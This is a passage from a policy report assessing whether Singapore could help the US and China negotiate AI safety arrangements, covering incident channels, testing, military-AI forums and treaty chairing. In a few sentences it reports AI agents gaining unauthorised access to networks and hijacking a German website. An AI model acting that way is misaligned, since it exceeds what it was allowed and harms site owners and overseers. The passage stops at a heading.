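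Singapore published its first national AI strategy in 2019, and Goode and colleagues found in 2023 that it focused on applying AI to public services and the economy. They also found a serious shortage of workers. Singapore produced 2,800 graduates in information and communications technology in 2020, while expected demand through 2024 was 60,000. The second national strategy, published in December 2023, set a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, about three times the number at the time. That total includes people who apply AI in banks and hospitals, so it is a poor guide to how many could audit a frontier developer. The United States and China were Singapore's two largest partners in AI research, which is more encouraging for a bridge state.

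Singapore's government plans to spend more than S$1 billion (about US$779 million) on public AI research through 2030 (The Nation Thailand, *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, 2026). The money is for research and training, not computing power. The sum is substantial for a small country, but it is less than 3% of what Anthropic raised in a single funding round in February 2026. Prime Minister Wong chairs a National AI Council, set up in 2026, which gives AI policy political weight at home but does not close the funding gap.

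### Power for the chips

Singapore has more than 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, from the digital development ministry (MDDI). In 2024, the government's Economic Development Board counted 1.4 gigawatts across more than 70 data centres. That is a lot for a city, but AI has to share it with banks, websites and cloud customers across the region. The developer of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned 1.2 gigawatts for AI on that one site.

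Electricity and land limit how far Singapore can catch up. The government paused new data centres in 2019, when they used about 5.3% of the country's electricity, and their share rose to 7% the following year, according to Singapore Law Watch. It lifted the pause in 2022 and has rationed new capacity since, awarding 80 megawatts in a first round. In a second round in August 2026, it chose four of more than 20 proposals and provisionally gave each operator 50 megawatts, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). Together, the four would have about a sixth of the capacity planned in Abilene.

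The winners must draw at least half their power from green sources. EDB required a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 or better, which means that a site whose computers use 40 megawatts may use at most 50 in total, including cooling. Officials will wait 18 to 24 months before reviewing whether another round is needed. When a member of parliament asked in September whether the government would raise its expansion target, MDDI (2026) promised growth "in a measured and sustainable way" and gave no new figure.

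Testing AI models takes far less computing power than training them, so these limits need not hold back the safety institute. But they make it unlikely that a company will train one of the world's largest models in Singapore. A company that wanted to would also have to obtain the chips, and the best ones are subject to American export licensing.

### The case for having no frontier developer

Singapore has no national champion in AI to protect when it drafts rules on testing or incidents. The Straits Times reported that Tan Kiat How, the minister of state for digital development, has compared the country's role in AI to its role in finance, where foreign companies and investors use Singapore because they can operate there with confidence.

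But Singapore has no frontier developer of its own, so its officials learn about frontier systems largely on terms that foreign companies set. In 2026, Singapore signed agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). The Microsoft agreement concerns ways to test frontier models for safety (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic's agreement also covers testing, but the company's regional policy head told The Business Times that it gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release (*Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). By contrast, British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024.

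Anthropic's new office is mainly commercial, and the company has no immediate plans for a core research operation there. The jobs it advertised were mostly in areas such as sales, finance and recruitment. Officials could call such an office after an incident, but few of its staff would know what had gone wrong inside the model.

The same week showed the limits of relying on goodwill. K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that governments wanted "full transparency immediately" when something happened, according to CNA. Anthropic promised to share information on incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can", The Business Times reported. That promise lets Anthropic decide how quickly it can responsibly share the information. A treaty could set a deadline instead, but Singapore cannot by itself impose one on an American or Chinese developer.

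### From testing to inspection

Writing test methods is the treaty work Singapore is best prepared to do. Its joint test with South Korea shows that a drafter would have to settle which tools an agent may use, how to treat unfinished runs, and when to stop a run. Singapore's environment allowed 60 steps per run, while South Korea's allowed 150 messages, and the two limits are not directly comparable. Engineers who have already run into such problems could write a much better testing annex than diplomats.

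They could also help a secretariat read incident reports and ask for missing records. Placing that secretariat in IMDA would be awkward, however, because IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital economy. Staffing figures are also not published, so it is hard to know how many experts Singapore could spare.

Singapore could realistically train inspectors, and it has the unusual advantage that they could practise at both American and Chinese companies' sites under one country's laws, if the companies agreed. According to Withers, the winners of its first 80-megawatt round of data-centre capacity included Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS and a joint venture between AirTrunk and China's ByteDance. The government might make cooperation a condition of future capacity, as it does with energy efficiency, though some companies would then build elsewhere.

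Singapore doesn't have enough AI expertise and computing power to check frontier training independently. Inspectors would need access to the developer's chips, code and logs, and enough experience to notice when a log was incomplete or left out a second training run. A treaty could grant the access. Singapore could try to hire experienced inspectors, but most people with this experience gained it at American or Chinese companies, and each government would worry about inspectors who used to work for the other side's laboratories.

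## Do Washington and Beijing need Singapore in order to talk about AI?

The United States and China would have to talk to each other long before an AI treaty brought in foreign inspectors. The best-known evidence that Singapore could help is that it hosted Xi Jinping's meeting with Ma Ying-jeou in 2015 and Donald Trump's with Kim Jong Un in 2018. Neither meeting was between American and Chinese leaders. By late November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year, each time in the United States or China.

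### Xi and Ma, 2015

Xi Jinping met Ma Ying-jeou, then president of Taiwan, at a Singapore hotel on 7 November 2015. Leaders of the two sides had not met since the Chinese civil war ended in 1949. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and does not treat its president as a head of state, which ruled out most places where presidents normally meet. Ma had hoped to see Xi at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but Beijing would not let him appear there alongside other leaders. Xi was about to visit Singapore anyway, and Taiwanese officials said Beijing suggested meeting there.

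Singapore suited both men. It recognised Beijing but kept unofficial ties with Taiwan, where its soldiers have trained since the 1970s, and in 1993 it had hosted talks between semi-official bodies from the two sides. In 2015 it provided security and otherwise kept out of the way. The leaders called each other "mister" to avoid the question of titles, and their delegations split the bill for dinner.

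Xi and Ma signed nothing and issued no joint statement. The main practical result was a hotline between the senior officials who handled relations across the Taiwan Strait, which opened at the end of December. In May 2016 Tsai Ing-wen became president of Taiwan without accepting Beijing's formula that both sides belong to one China. The hotline had worked for less than five months when Beijing suspended official contact and stopped answering Taipei's calls, and Singapore could do nothing about that.

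### Trump and Kim, 2018

Trump and Kim met on Sentosa, a Singaporean resort island, on 12 June 2018. Trump had earlier suggested meeting at the border between the two Koreas. Singapore was easier for both sides because North Korea had an embassy there and the Americans knew its security services well. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said that Singapore had not asked to host the summit but had agreed when the two governments approached it.

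Singapore did more as host this time. Its foreign minister, Balakrishnan, visited both Washington and Pyongyang in the week before the summit. Singapore spent S$16.3 million (about US$12 million), much of it on security, and paid for Kim's hotel.

The two leaders signed a short joint statement in which Kim committed North Korea to "work toward complete denuclearization". The statement did not define the phrase, set a timetable or provide for inspections. In July 2018, North Korea handed over 55 boxes of remains of American war dead, fulfilling one of the few promises that anyone could check. The two governments held their second summit in Hanoi instead of Singapore in February 2019, about eight months after the first. It collapsed, and North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022.

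### Why the precedent fits badly

At both meetings, a great power was dealing with a government it had no diplomatic relations with. Neither side had an embassy in the other's capital to arrange a visit, and travelling there would have looked like a large concession. Meeting in a third country solved both problems. The United States and China do not have these problems, because they have had full diplomatic relations since 1979 and their presidents exchange state visits.

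Singapore does not appear to have ever hosted a formal summit between American and Chinese leaders, although the two countries' defence ministers have met there. It came closest in November 2009, when Barack Obama and Hu Jintao both attended an APEC summit there, but they held their formal talks in Beijing two days later.

Singapore's record therefore shows that it can protect two difficult guests, keep a secret and organise a summit in about a month. Those skills would matter if American and Chinese leaders ever became unwilling to visit each other, but the record doesn't show that Singapore has any influence over what its guests agree on.

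### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Washington and Beijing held their first official talks devoted to AI in a third country, Switzerland, on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry in Geneva. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement.

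Joe Biden and Xi reached a more concrete result in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and had no means of verification, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

The United States and China held no formal AI dialogue for two years after the Geneva talks, as Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Neither government has said that Singapore carried messages about AI between them in that period.

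### The 2026 talks

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI between their governments. They agreed to hold one, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the two sides did not formalise it at the time.

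American officials had a fairly specific agenda for the first session. They wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries could police themselves and share information, according to a Reuters source cited in The Business Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. They also planned to complain about distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one. In early September, three American agencies had publicly accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, an accusation Beijing called groundless.

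US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Reuters had expected the talks to cover only AI, but China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks gives AI safety the attention of two powerful officials who already meet often, but a breakdown in those talks could also end the AI dialogue.

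A few days later in Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The summit produced two agreements on AI, one for a continuing dialogue and one for a channel for reporting incidents. The White House published its version in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua published China's version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

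The leaders met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called there for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, Global Times (2026) reported. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
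|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Absent from the list of eight outcomes |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no reference to military decisions |

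The September accounts match closely apart from the name, but the November ones do not. No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 20 November, the United States had not published its own account of the meeting (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

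Bessent's wording was also loose. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Those are different rules. For example, many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. If their software counted as AI, the first rule would forbid automatic firing and the second probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

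The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons is therefore the firmer of the two, even though it covers less. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it. A good chair would have asked both delegations to approve the same sentence before they left. Singapore could give that sort of help, but either government could also have asked for a shared sentence in Shenzhen without a chair.

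### An incident channel without a definition

The planned incident channel resembles the invented treaty clause on reporting AI incidents and has the same gap. In a November speech, Bessent said the channel should let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But the September announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two days before Shenzhen, public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

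The two sides did not publicly settle these points in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they had agreed only in principle to explore the mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel.

Specialists VOA interviewed before the meeting disagreed about what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test, since the company is American, but it might not meet Chan's.

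Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without those rules, an official in Washington could learn about an accident at an American laboratory from the news, at the same time as Beijing. The two governments would also need technical staff to run the channel. Singapore's testers could help write a definition, but only the American and Chinese governments can make their companies report.

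### Trump's "joint guardrails"

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted Trump's position with Xi's appeal in Shanghai in July for shared governance rules and technical standards.

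Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He gave no details. The announcement partly reversed his resistance to regulation, but it is consistent with his earlier statement if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and is willing to make a deal with one rival leader.

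That reading is bad for Singapore's prospects, because a bargain between two leaders leaves little for a third country to do.

Trump and Xi's next opportunity to discuss AI was also in one of their own countries. They were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce, and its report mentioned no plan for an AI text. By the end of November, Singapore did not appear to have publicly offered to host the AI dialogue. Such an offer would have added little while the leaders were meeting every few weeks.

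### If the channel breaks

The arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. Trump has about two years left in office. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents.

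Those institutions are still limited, and the two governments have much to disagree about. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

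If Beijing or Washington suspended the dialogue, Singapore could pass on private offers to restart it, but it would be less useful for urgent warnings. An AI agent can spread through computer networks in hours, and sending the alert through a third capital would delay it and let another government see it, making sensitive information harder to protect. Triolo thought the incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

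Even private offers need a willing recipient. The hotline between Beijing and Taipei failed because one side no longer wanted to use it.

### When other countries have to join

A channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries that have already had trouble with AI agents. In the Medicare case, an American company built the agent, but the portal was Australian. Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. Triolo's trigger would not require a warning in either case, because neither happened in the United States or China. Australia and Germany would have to rely on their own arrangements with Washington.

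Singapore has a stronger claim to a role in getting warnings to other countries than in the bilateral talks. It could bring in governments that want warnings but are not part of those talks, perhaps by asking Washington and Beijing to share their alerts with any affected country. American officials might accept this more readily than a global regulator, since it would not limit what anyone builds. But neither power has publicly proposed it, and both would probably want their own channel to work first.

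### Unofficial talks between experts

Experts can keep talking when governments stop, because they do not need official instructions, and they can test ideas that no minister is ready to propose. Diplomats call such meetings track-two dialogues. The most established one on AI pairs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy with the Brookings Institution in Washington. They held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has published three reports on AI terminology, which is useful preparation for a treaty in two languages.

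The two institutions organised that dialogue themselves and continued it during the gap in official talks. Other expert groups have also mostly met outside Singapore. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held private talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, held their first four meetings in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

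The best evidence for Singapore's role as a bridge is the scientific meetings behind the Singapore Consensus, though these included many other countries and were not a US–China dialogue. The first took place in April 2025, about halfway through the two years without official talks. The second was under way on 19 May 2026, the day China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to resume them. The first meeting brought American and Chinese researchers together when their officials were not discussing AI, but there is no sign that either meeting influenced the governments' decision to resume talks.

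Practical reasons help explain why they came. A leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, was taking place in Singapore that week, so many of the scientists were already in town. American and Chinese citizens can both make short visits to Singapore without a visa. A few weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

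## Could Asian security forums host talks on military AI?

American and Chinese defence officials, like the scientists, are often in the same Asian city for reasons other than AI. Three regional forums invite both governments every year. Singapore hosts one of them and will lead the other two in 2027 as ASEAN chair.

| Forum | Who attends | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Shangri-La Dialogue | Defence ministers, officers and scholars from about 45 countries | Speeches and private meetings, with no negotiated text |
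| ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus) | Defence ministers from ASEAN's 11 members and eight partners | Joint statements by consensus, expert groups, military exercises |
| ASEAN Regional Forum | Foreign ministers from 27 participants, including North Korea and the European Union | A chair's statement and voluntary measures, by consensus |

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has run the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore since 2002. Ministers give speeches, take questions and meet each other privately. A minister can raise a tentative idea about military AI there without having to defend a draft, but the event produces no agreement for governments to sign. China also has some reason to see it as an American event. In AsiaOne's *'Where is China' ask delegates at Asian defence forum* (2026), the veteran Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan said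 its main purpose had always been to anchor the United States in Southeast Asia, and that having China's defence minister there was nice but not essential.

The ADMM-Plus is an official body that has met since 2010. Its eight partners are Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Any of the 19 governments can block a joint statement. In 2015 ministers abandoned a planned declaration because the United States and China could not agree whether to mention the South China Sea. Expert working groups do the practical work between meetings. An ASEAN member and a partner jointly lead each group. For example, the Philippines and Japan lead the one on maritime security, according to Daily Tribune's *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (2026).

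The ASEAN Regional Forum began in 1994 and also works without votes. Its founders hoped it would progress from building confidence to preventing conflicts and eventually to resolving them, but it has mostly stayed at the first stage. Its participants have set up a contact directory for cybersecurity incidents, which they could extend to AI fairly easily. But foreign ministries run the forum, so military officers have a smaller role.

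### Ten chances to meet

From 2022 to 2026, the Shangri-La Dialogue and the ADMM-Plus gave the American and Chinese defence ministers ten chances to talk. They took four.

| Year | Shangri-La Dialogue | ADMM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ministers held talks | Ministers held talks in Cambodia |
| 2023 | China refused talks; the ministers shook hands at dinner | No Chinese minister came to Indonesia |
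| 2024 | Ministers held talks | China refused talks in Laos |
| 2025 | No Chinese minister came | Ministers held talks in Malaysia |
| 2026 | No Chinese minister came | China sent only an attaché to the Philippines |

The reasons varied. In June 2023 China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, and by that November Beijing had dismissed him but not yet named a successor. The next minister, Dong Jun, met his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore in 2024. TAG24's *China leaders skip Asia defense summit where Hegseth serves as headline speaker* (2026) described the meeting as the first substantive face-to-face talks between the two countries' ministers in 18 months. Six months later Dong refused to see Austin in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

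Dong has skipped the Shangri-La Dialogue since then. Diplomats told AsiaOne that Beijing may have wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called China a threat in his speech there. Chong Ja Ian thought China was avoiding hard questions, including some about corruption purges in its armed forces. He also wondered how much authority a delegation of mostly researchers had, which would matter if one of them made an offer on AI.

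China seems to have stayed away in 2026 more to avoid the events themselves than to avoid the Americans. Dong met Hegseth in China that May, during Trump's visit and weeks before the Singapore forum. They had also agreed in Malaysia the previous November to set up military communication channels, according to Military Times' *US, China reportedly agree to set up military communication channels* (2025).

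The problem at the October 2026 meeting in the Philippine province of Cebu was China's relations with the host. Bloomberg's *China downgrades envoy to South-east Asian meeting after sea row* (2026) linked China's decision to send a lower-ranking envoy to its territorial dispute with the Philippines. A spokesman for China's defence ministry accused an unnamed Philippine politician of abusing the chairmanship to obstruct China's participation, according to *China blames ‘self-serving’ PH politician for scaled-back ASEAN defense presence* (2026). He did not describe the obstacles. Philippine defence secretary Gilberto Teodoro, who chaired the meeting, rejected the accusation and said that only ASEAN members could characterise ASEAN's processes.

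A Singaporean chair should do better, since Singapore has no territorial claim in the South China Sea. China's defence minister has historically attended the ADMM-Plus, according to *China blames ‘self-serving’ PH politician for scaled-back ASEAN defense presence*, so attendance has been more regular than the table of talks implies. But a minister who attends can still refuse to meet the Americans, as Dong did in Laos.

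### What the forums have said about AI

ASEAN's defence ministers have gone furthest, adopting a joint statement at a retreat in Malaysia in February 2025. It warned that military AI could cause an arms race or miscalculation and make it easier for conflicts to start (ASEAN, 2025). At the same retreat, Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, urged the ministers to work together on AI, according to MINDEF, Singapore's defence ministry.

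The ministers promised to promote responsible use and agreed that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". Under that principle, a government could not excuse an accident by blaming the software. The statement also recognised a need for safeguards relating to human judgement and control over the use of force, but did not specify any, so both a commander who approves a list of targets in advance and one who approves each shot could claim to comply.

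They also promised to share knowledge and technology, to build military expertise through existing cyber defence bodies, and to encourage the ADMM-Plus expert groups to include AI in their work where appropriate. They did not create an expert group on AI. The statement mentions ASEAN's civilian AI guide only as a welcome development. More importantly, the statement does not bind the United States or China, because only ASEAN's members adopted it.

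The wider ADMM-Plus has been vaguer. Malay Mail (2025) reported that its ministers agreed in November 2025 to share more information and continue confidence-building measures against security challenges in general. At the same meeting, Chan Chun Sing, Singapore's current defence minister, called for new norms in emerging domains, but his examples were cybersecurity and network infrastructure (MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers’ Meeting-Plus Charts Way Forward at the 15th Anniversary* (2025)). Daily Tribune's *ASEAN defense talks yield new initiatives, security agreements* (2026) listed no outcomes specifically about AI from the 2026 meetings. The outcomes it listed covered subjects such as young officers, chemical and biological threats, and closer coordination with the ASEAN Regional Forum.

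Speeches at the Shangri-La Dialogue have addressed AI. Chan told the 2026 meeting that countries could not be "held hostage by the lowest common denominator" as new domains developed, according to The Straits Times' *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries*. He wanted smaller groups of willing countries to build trust in areas such as AI, and mentioned Singapore's work with the Netherlands and South Korea. Those two countries had started a separate series of summits on military AI.

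### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce political declarations that governments may endorse but that have no legal force. Singapore has actively supported the summits, and in February 2024 it hosted a two-day Asian consultation with the Netherlands and South Korea. *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), from South Korea's Foreign Ministry, lists officials from 12 other countries as attending, including China, India and most of Singapore's larger ASEAN neighbours, but not the United States. Seven months later Singapore was one of five co-hosts of the second summit, in Seoul.

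| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

*Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024) is the source of the figure for The Hague and describes China as one of the endorsers. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, does too, although a later Reuters report left China out. China sent a delegation to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussion but would not support the final document (Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024)). China's earlier participation in Singapore's consultation had not committed it to supporting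 that document.

The A Coruña document had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. It also asked states to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". Even so, 50 of the 85 countries present declined to sign that day. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that some hesitated because of tension between the United States and Europe, and that others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Singapore clearly supports responsible military AI, but by July the only other ASEAN endorser listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) was the Philippines.

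The United States also hardened its position at the United Nations, supporting a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposing a similar one in 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution arranged informal talks in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. Explaining its vote, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

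A year after Biden and Xi made their Lima commitment, the General Assembly voted on a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States voted against it and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The resolution covered more than the Lima commitment, which may partly explain their votes. But both governments were evidently more willing to affirm human control to each other than to support a demand for it from other countries.

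RSIS noted that the third REAIM summit ended without any indication that there would be a fourth. Singapore could volunteer to host one. A more modest option, which RSIS (2025) had already raised, is to make the regional consultations permanent. China has attended one in Singapore, so holding them annually and also inviting the United States would be worth trying.

### How a naval code reached ASEAN

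Asian forums have been more useful for spreading rules than for writing them. The best example is the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a set of signals and safety procedures for warships that meet unexpectedly. It advises captains not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at ships they encounter.

Naval professionals negotiated the code at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting of navy chiefs that is separate from ASEAN. China would not accept a version in 2012. In 2014, when China hosted the symposium in Qingdao, 21 navies adopted the code, including China's and the United States'. It was voluntary, so no legislature had to ratify it.

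In September 2016, the leaders of ASEAN and China issued a joint statement applying the code in the South China Sea. Singapore chaired the ADMM-Plus in 2018, and that October the forum's ministers backed the code as a practical way to build confidence. Ships from ASEAN and China practised using it together the same month. Under Singapore's chairmanship, ASEAN's defence ministers also adopted similar voluntary guidelines for encounters between military aircraft.

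An AI version might begin with uncrewed ships. Suppose a patrol boat with nobody aboard approaches a frigate and does not answer the radio. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether the boat has lost its link to its operators, is following its program or is about to attack. Navies could agree to use a common signal when software is steering, give advance notice of large trials, and name an officer whom others can call when a boat behaves unexpectedly. They would also need shared definitions, because a boat that follows a fixed route and one that chooses its own targets call for different responses. These measures would not require either side to reveal its software or give up a weapon.

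Naval specialists could write the first draft outside ASEAN, as they did with CUES. The ADMM-Plus maritime security group could then test the signals in exercises and bring any changes to the ministers. Singapore could help at each stage, particularly if it chaired the meeting that adopted the result. The same method could help with the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen, since officers would have to agree on what counts as a decision before they could rehearse.

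CUES also shows that voluntary rules guarantee little. On 30 September 2018, four years after the Chinese and US navies accepted the code, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a reef in the South China Sea. The code doesn't cover coast guards, which are involved in many of the region's worst confrontations.

### Binding limits are a different matter

These forums would find it much harder to agree on a ban on certain autonomous weapons, or on a legal duty to keep a person in charge of each attack. Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against the 2025 UN resolution, which did little more than arrange further talks. All three belong to the ASEAN Regional Forum, and Russia and the United States also belong to the ADMM-Plus. Under consensus rules, any one of them could block a binding text.

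Disputes over the South China Sea would also hinder talks. *Defense modernization, regional security take center stage in Cebu talks* (SunStar, 2026) cites a Philippine official who said the disputes almost always came up at these meetings. Limits on military AI would affect the drones and patrol vessels that the claimants use there, so governments would judge each clause by its effect on their position at sea. ASEAN and China agreed in 2002 to work towards a code of conduct for those waters, and Hegseth was still urging ASEAN to speed up that work in 2025.

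None of the three forums has inspectors to check compliance, and ministers who meet once a year cannot do the daily bargaining that a treaty needs. The ministers could still ask a separate conference to negotiate a treaty if the United States and China both agreed.

In its year as chair, Singapore will be helping to write a US–ASEAN defence framework while trying to bring China's defence minister back to the ADMM-Plus. Hegseth proposed the framework in Cebu and said Washington was ready to begin work on it with Singapore (*Hegseth pushes US-ASEAN defense framework as China scales back at talks* (2026)). MINDEF said it looked forward to facilitating the proposal and pointed out that ASEAN already holds exercises with China, India and Russia as well as the United States (The Straits Times, *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (2026)).

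## What have Singaporean chairs achieved in treaty negotiations?

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 by rotation, but delegations elect the chair of a United Nations conference, and they have picked Singaporeans for some difficult jobs. Tommy Koh led the last two years of the conference that wrote the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Rena Lee presided over the talks on the High Seas Treaty, and Burhan Gafoor chaired a UN working group on cyber security.

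| | Law of the Sea Convention | High Seas Treaty | Cyber working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean chair | Koh, 1981–82 | Lee, 2018–23 | Gafoor, 2021–25 |
| Adoption | Vote of 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Binding on states that join | Voluntary |
| United States | Voted against and has never joined | Signed in 2023 but had not ratified when the treaty took effect | Joined the consensus |
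| China | Signed in 1982, ratified in 1996 | Signed in 2023 and later ratified | Joined the consensus |

An elected chair stops speaking for his or her own country. In his lecture notes, *The Art and Science of Chairing Major Inter-Governmental Conferences*, Koh told future chairs not to carry their country's agenda and to let someone else speak for it. This can work against the country's interests. Singapore has very little sea, and at the law of the sea conference it belonged to a group of landlocked and "geographically disadvantaged" states that stood to lose from wide coastal zones. Koh nonetheless presided over the adoption of a convention that gives coastal states rights to the fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles. If Singapore had led the drafting, its first text would probably have had narrower zones.

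### Tommy Koh and the law of the sea

The conference opened in 1973. It had 25 agenda items, 164 participating states and no preparatory documents, as Koh recalled in *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*. Delegations therefore first agreed on how to make decisions. Under a "Gentlemen's Agreement" of November 1973, they could not vote on a question of substance until the conference had determined that all efforts at general agreement were exhausted.

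They also adopted the package deal, in which states negotiate all the issues together and accept or reject the result as a whole. Treves explained in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that a state could accept a clause it disliked if it thought the package brought more advantages than disadvantages.

For example, many coastal states wanted a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, which would put important straits inside national waters. Koh said in Marina Civil's interview *Tommy Koh on undersea sabotage* that the major powers feared coastal states could then stop their ships. So the coastal states got 12 miles, and the powers got transit passage, a right to sail through straits that also covers warships and submarines.

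#### One text instead of many

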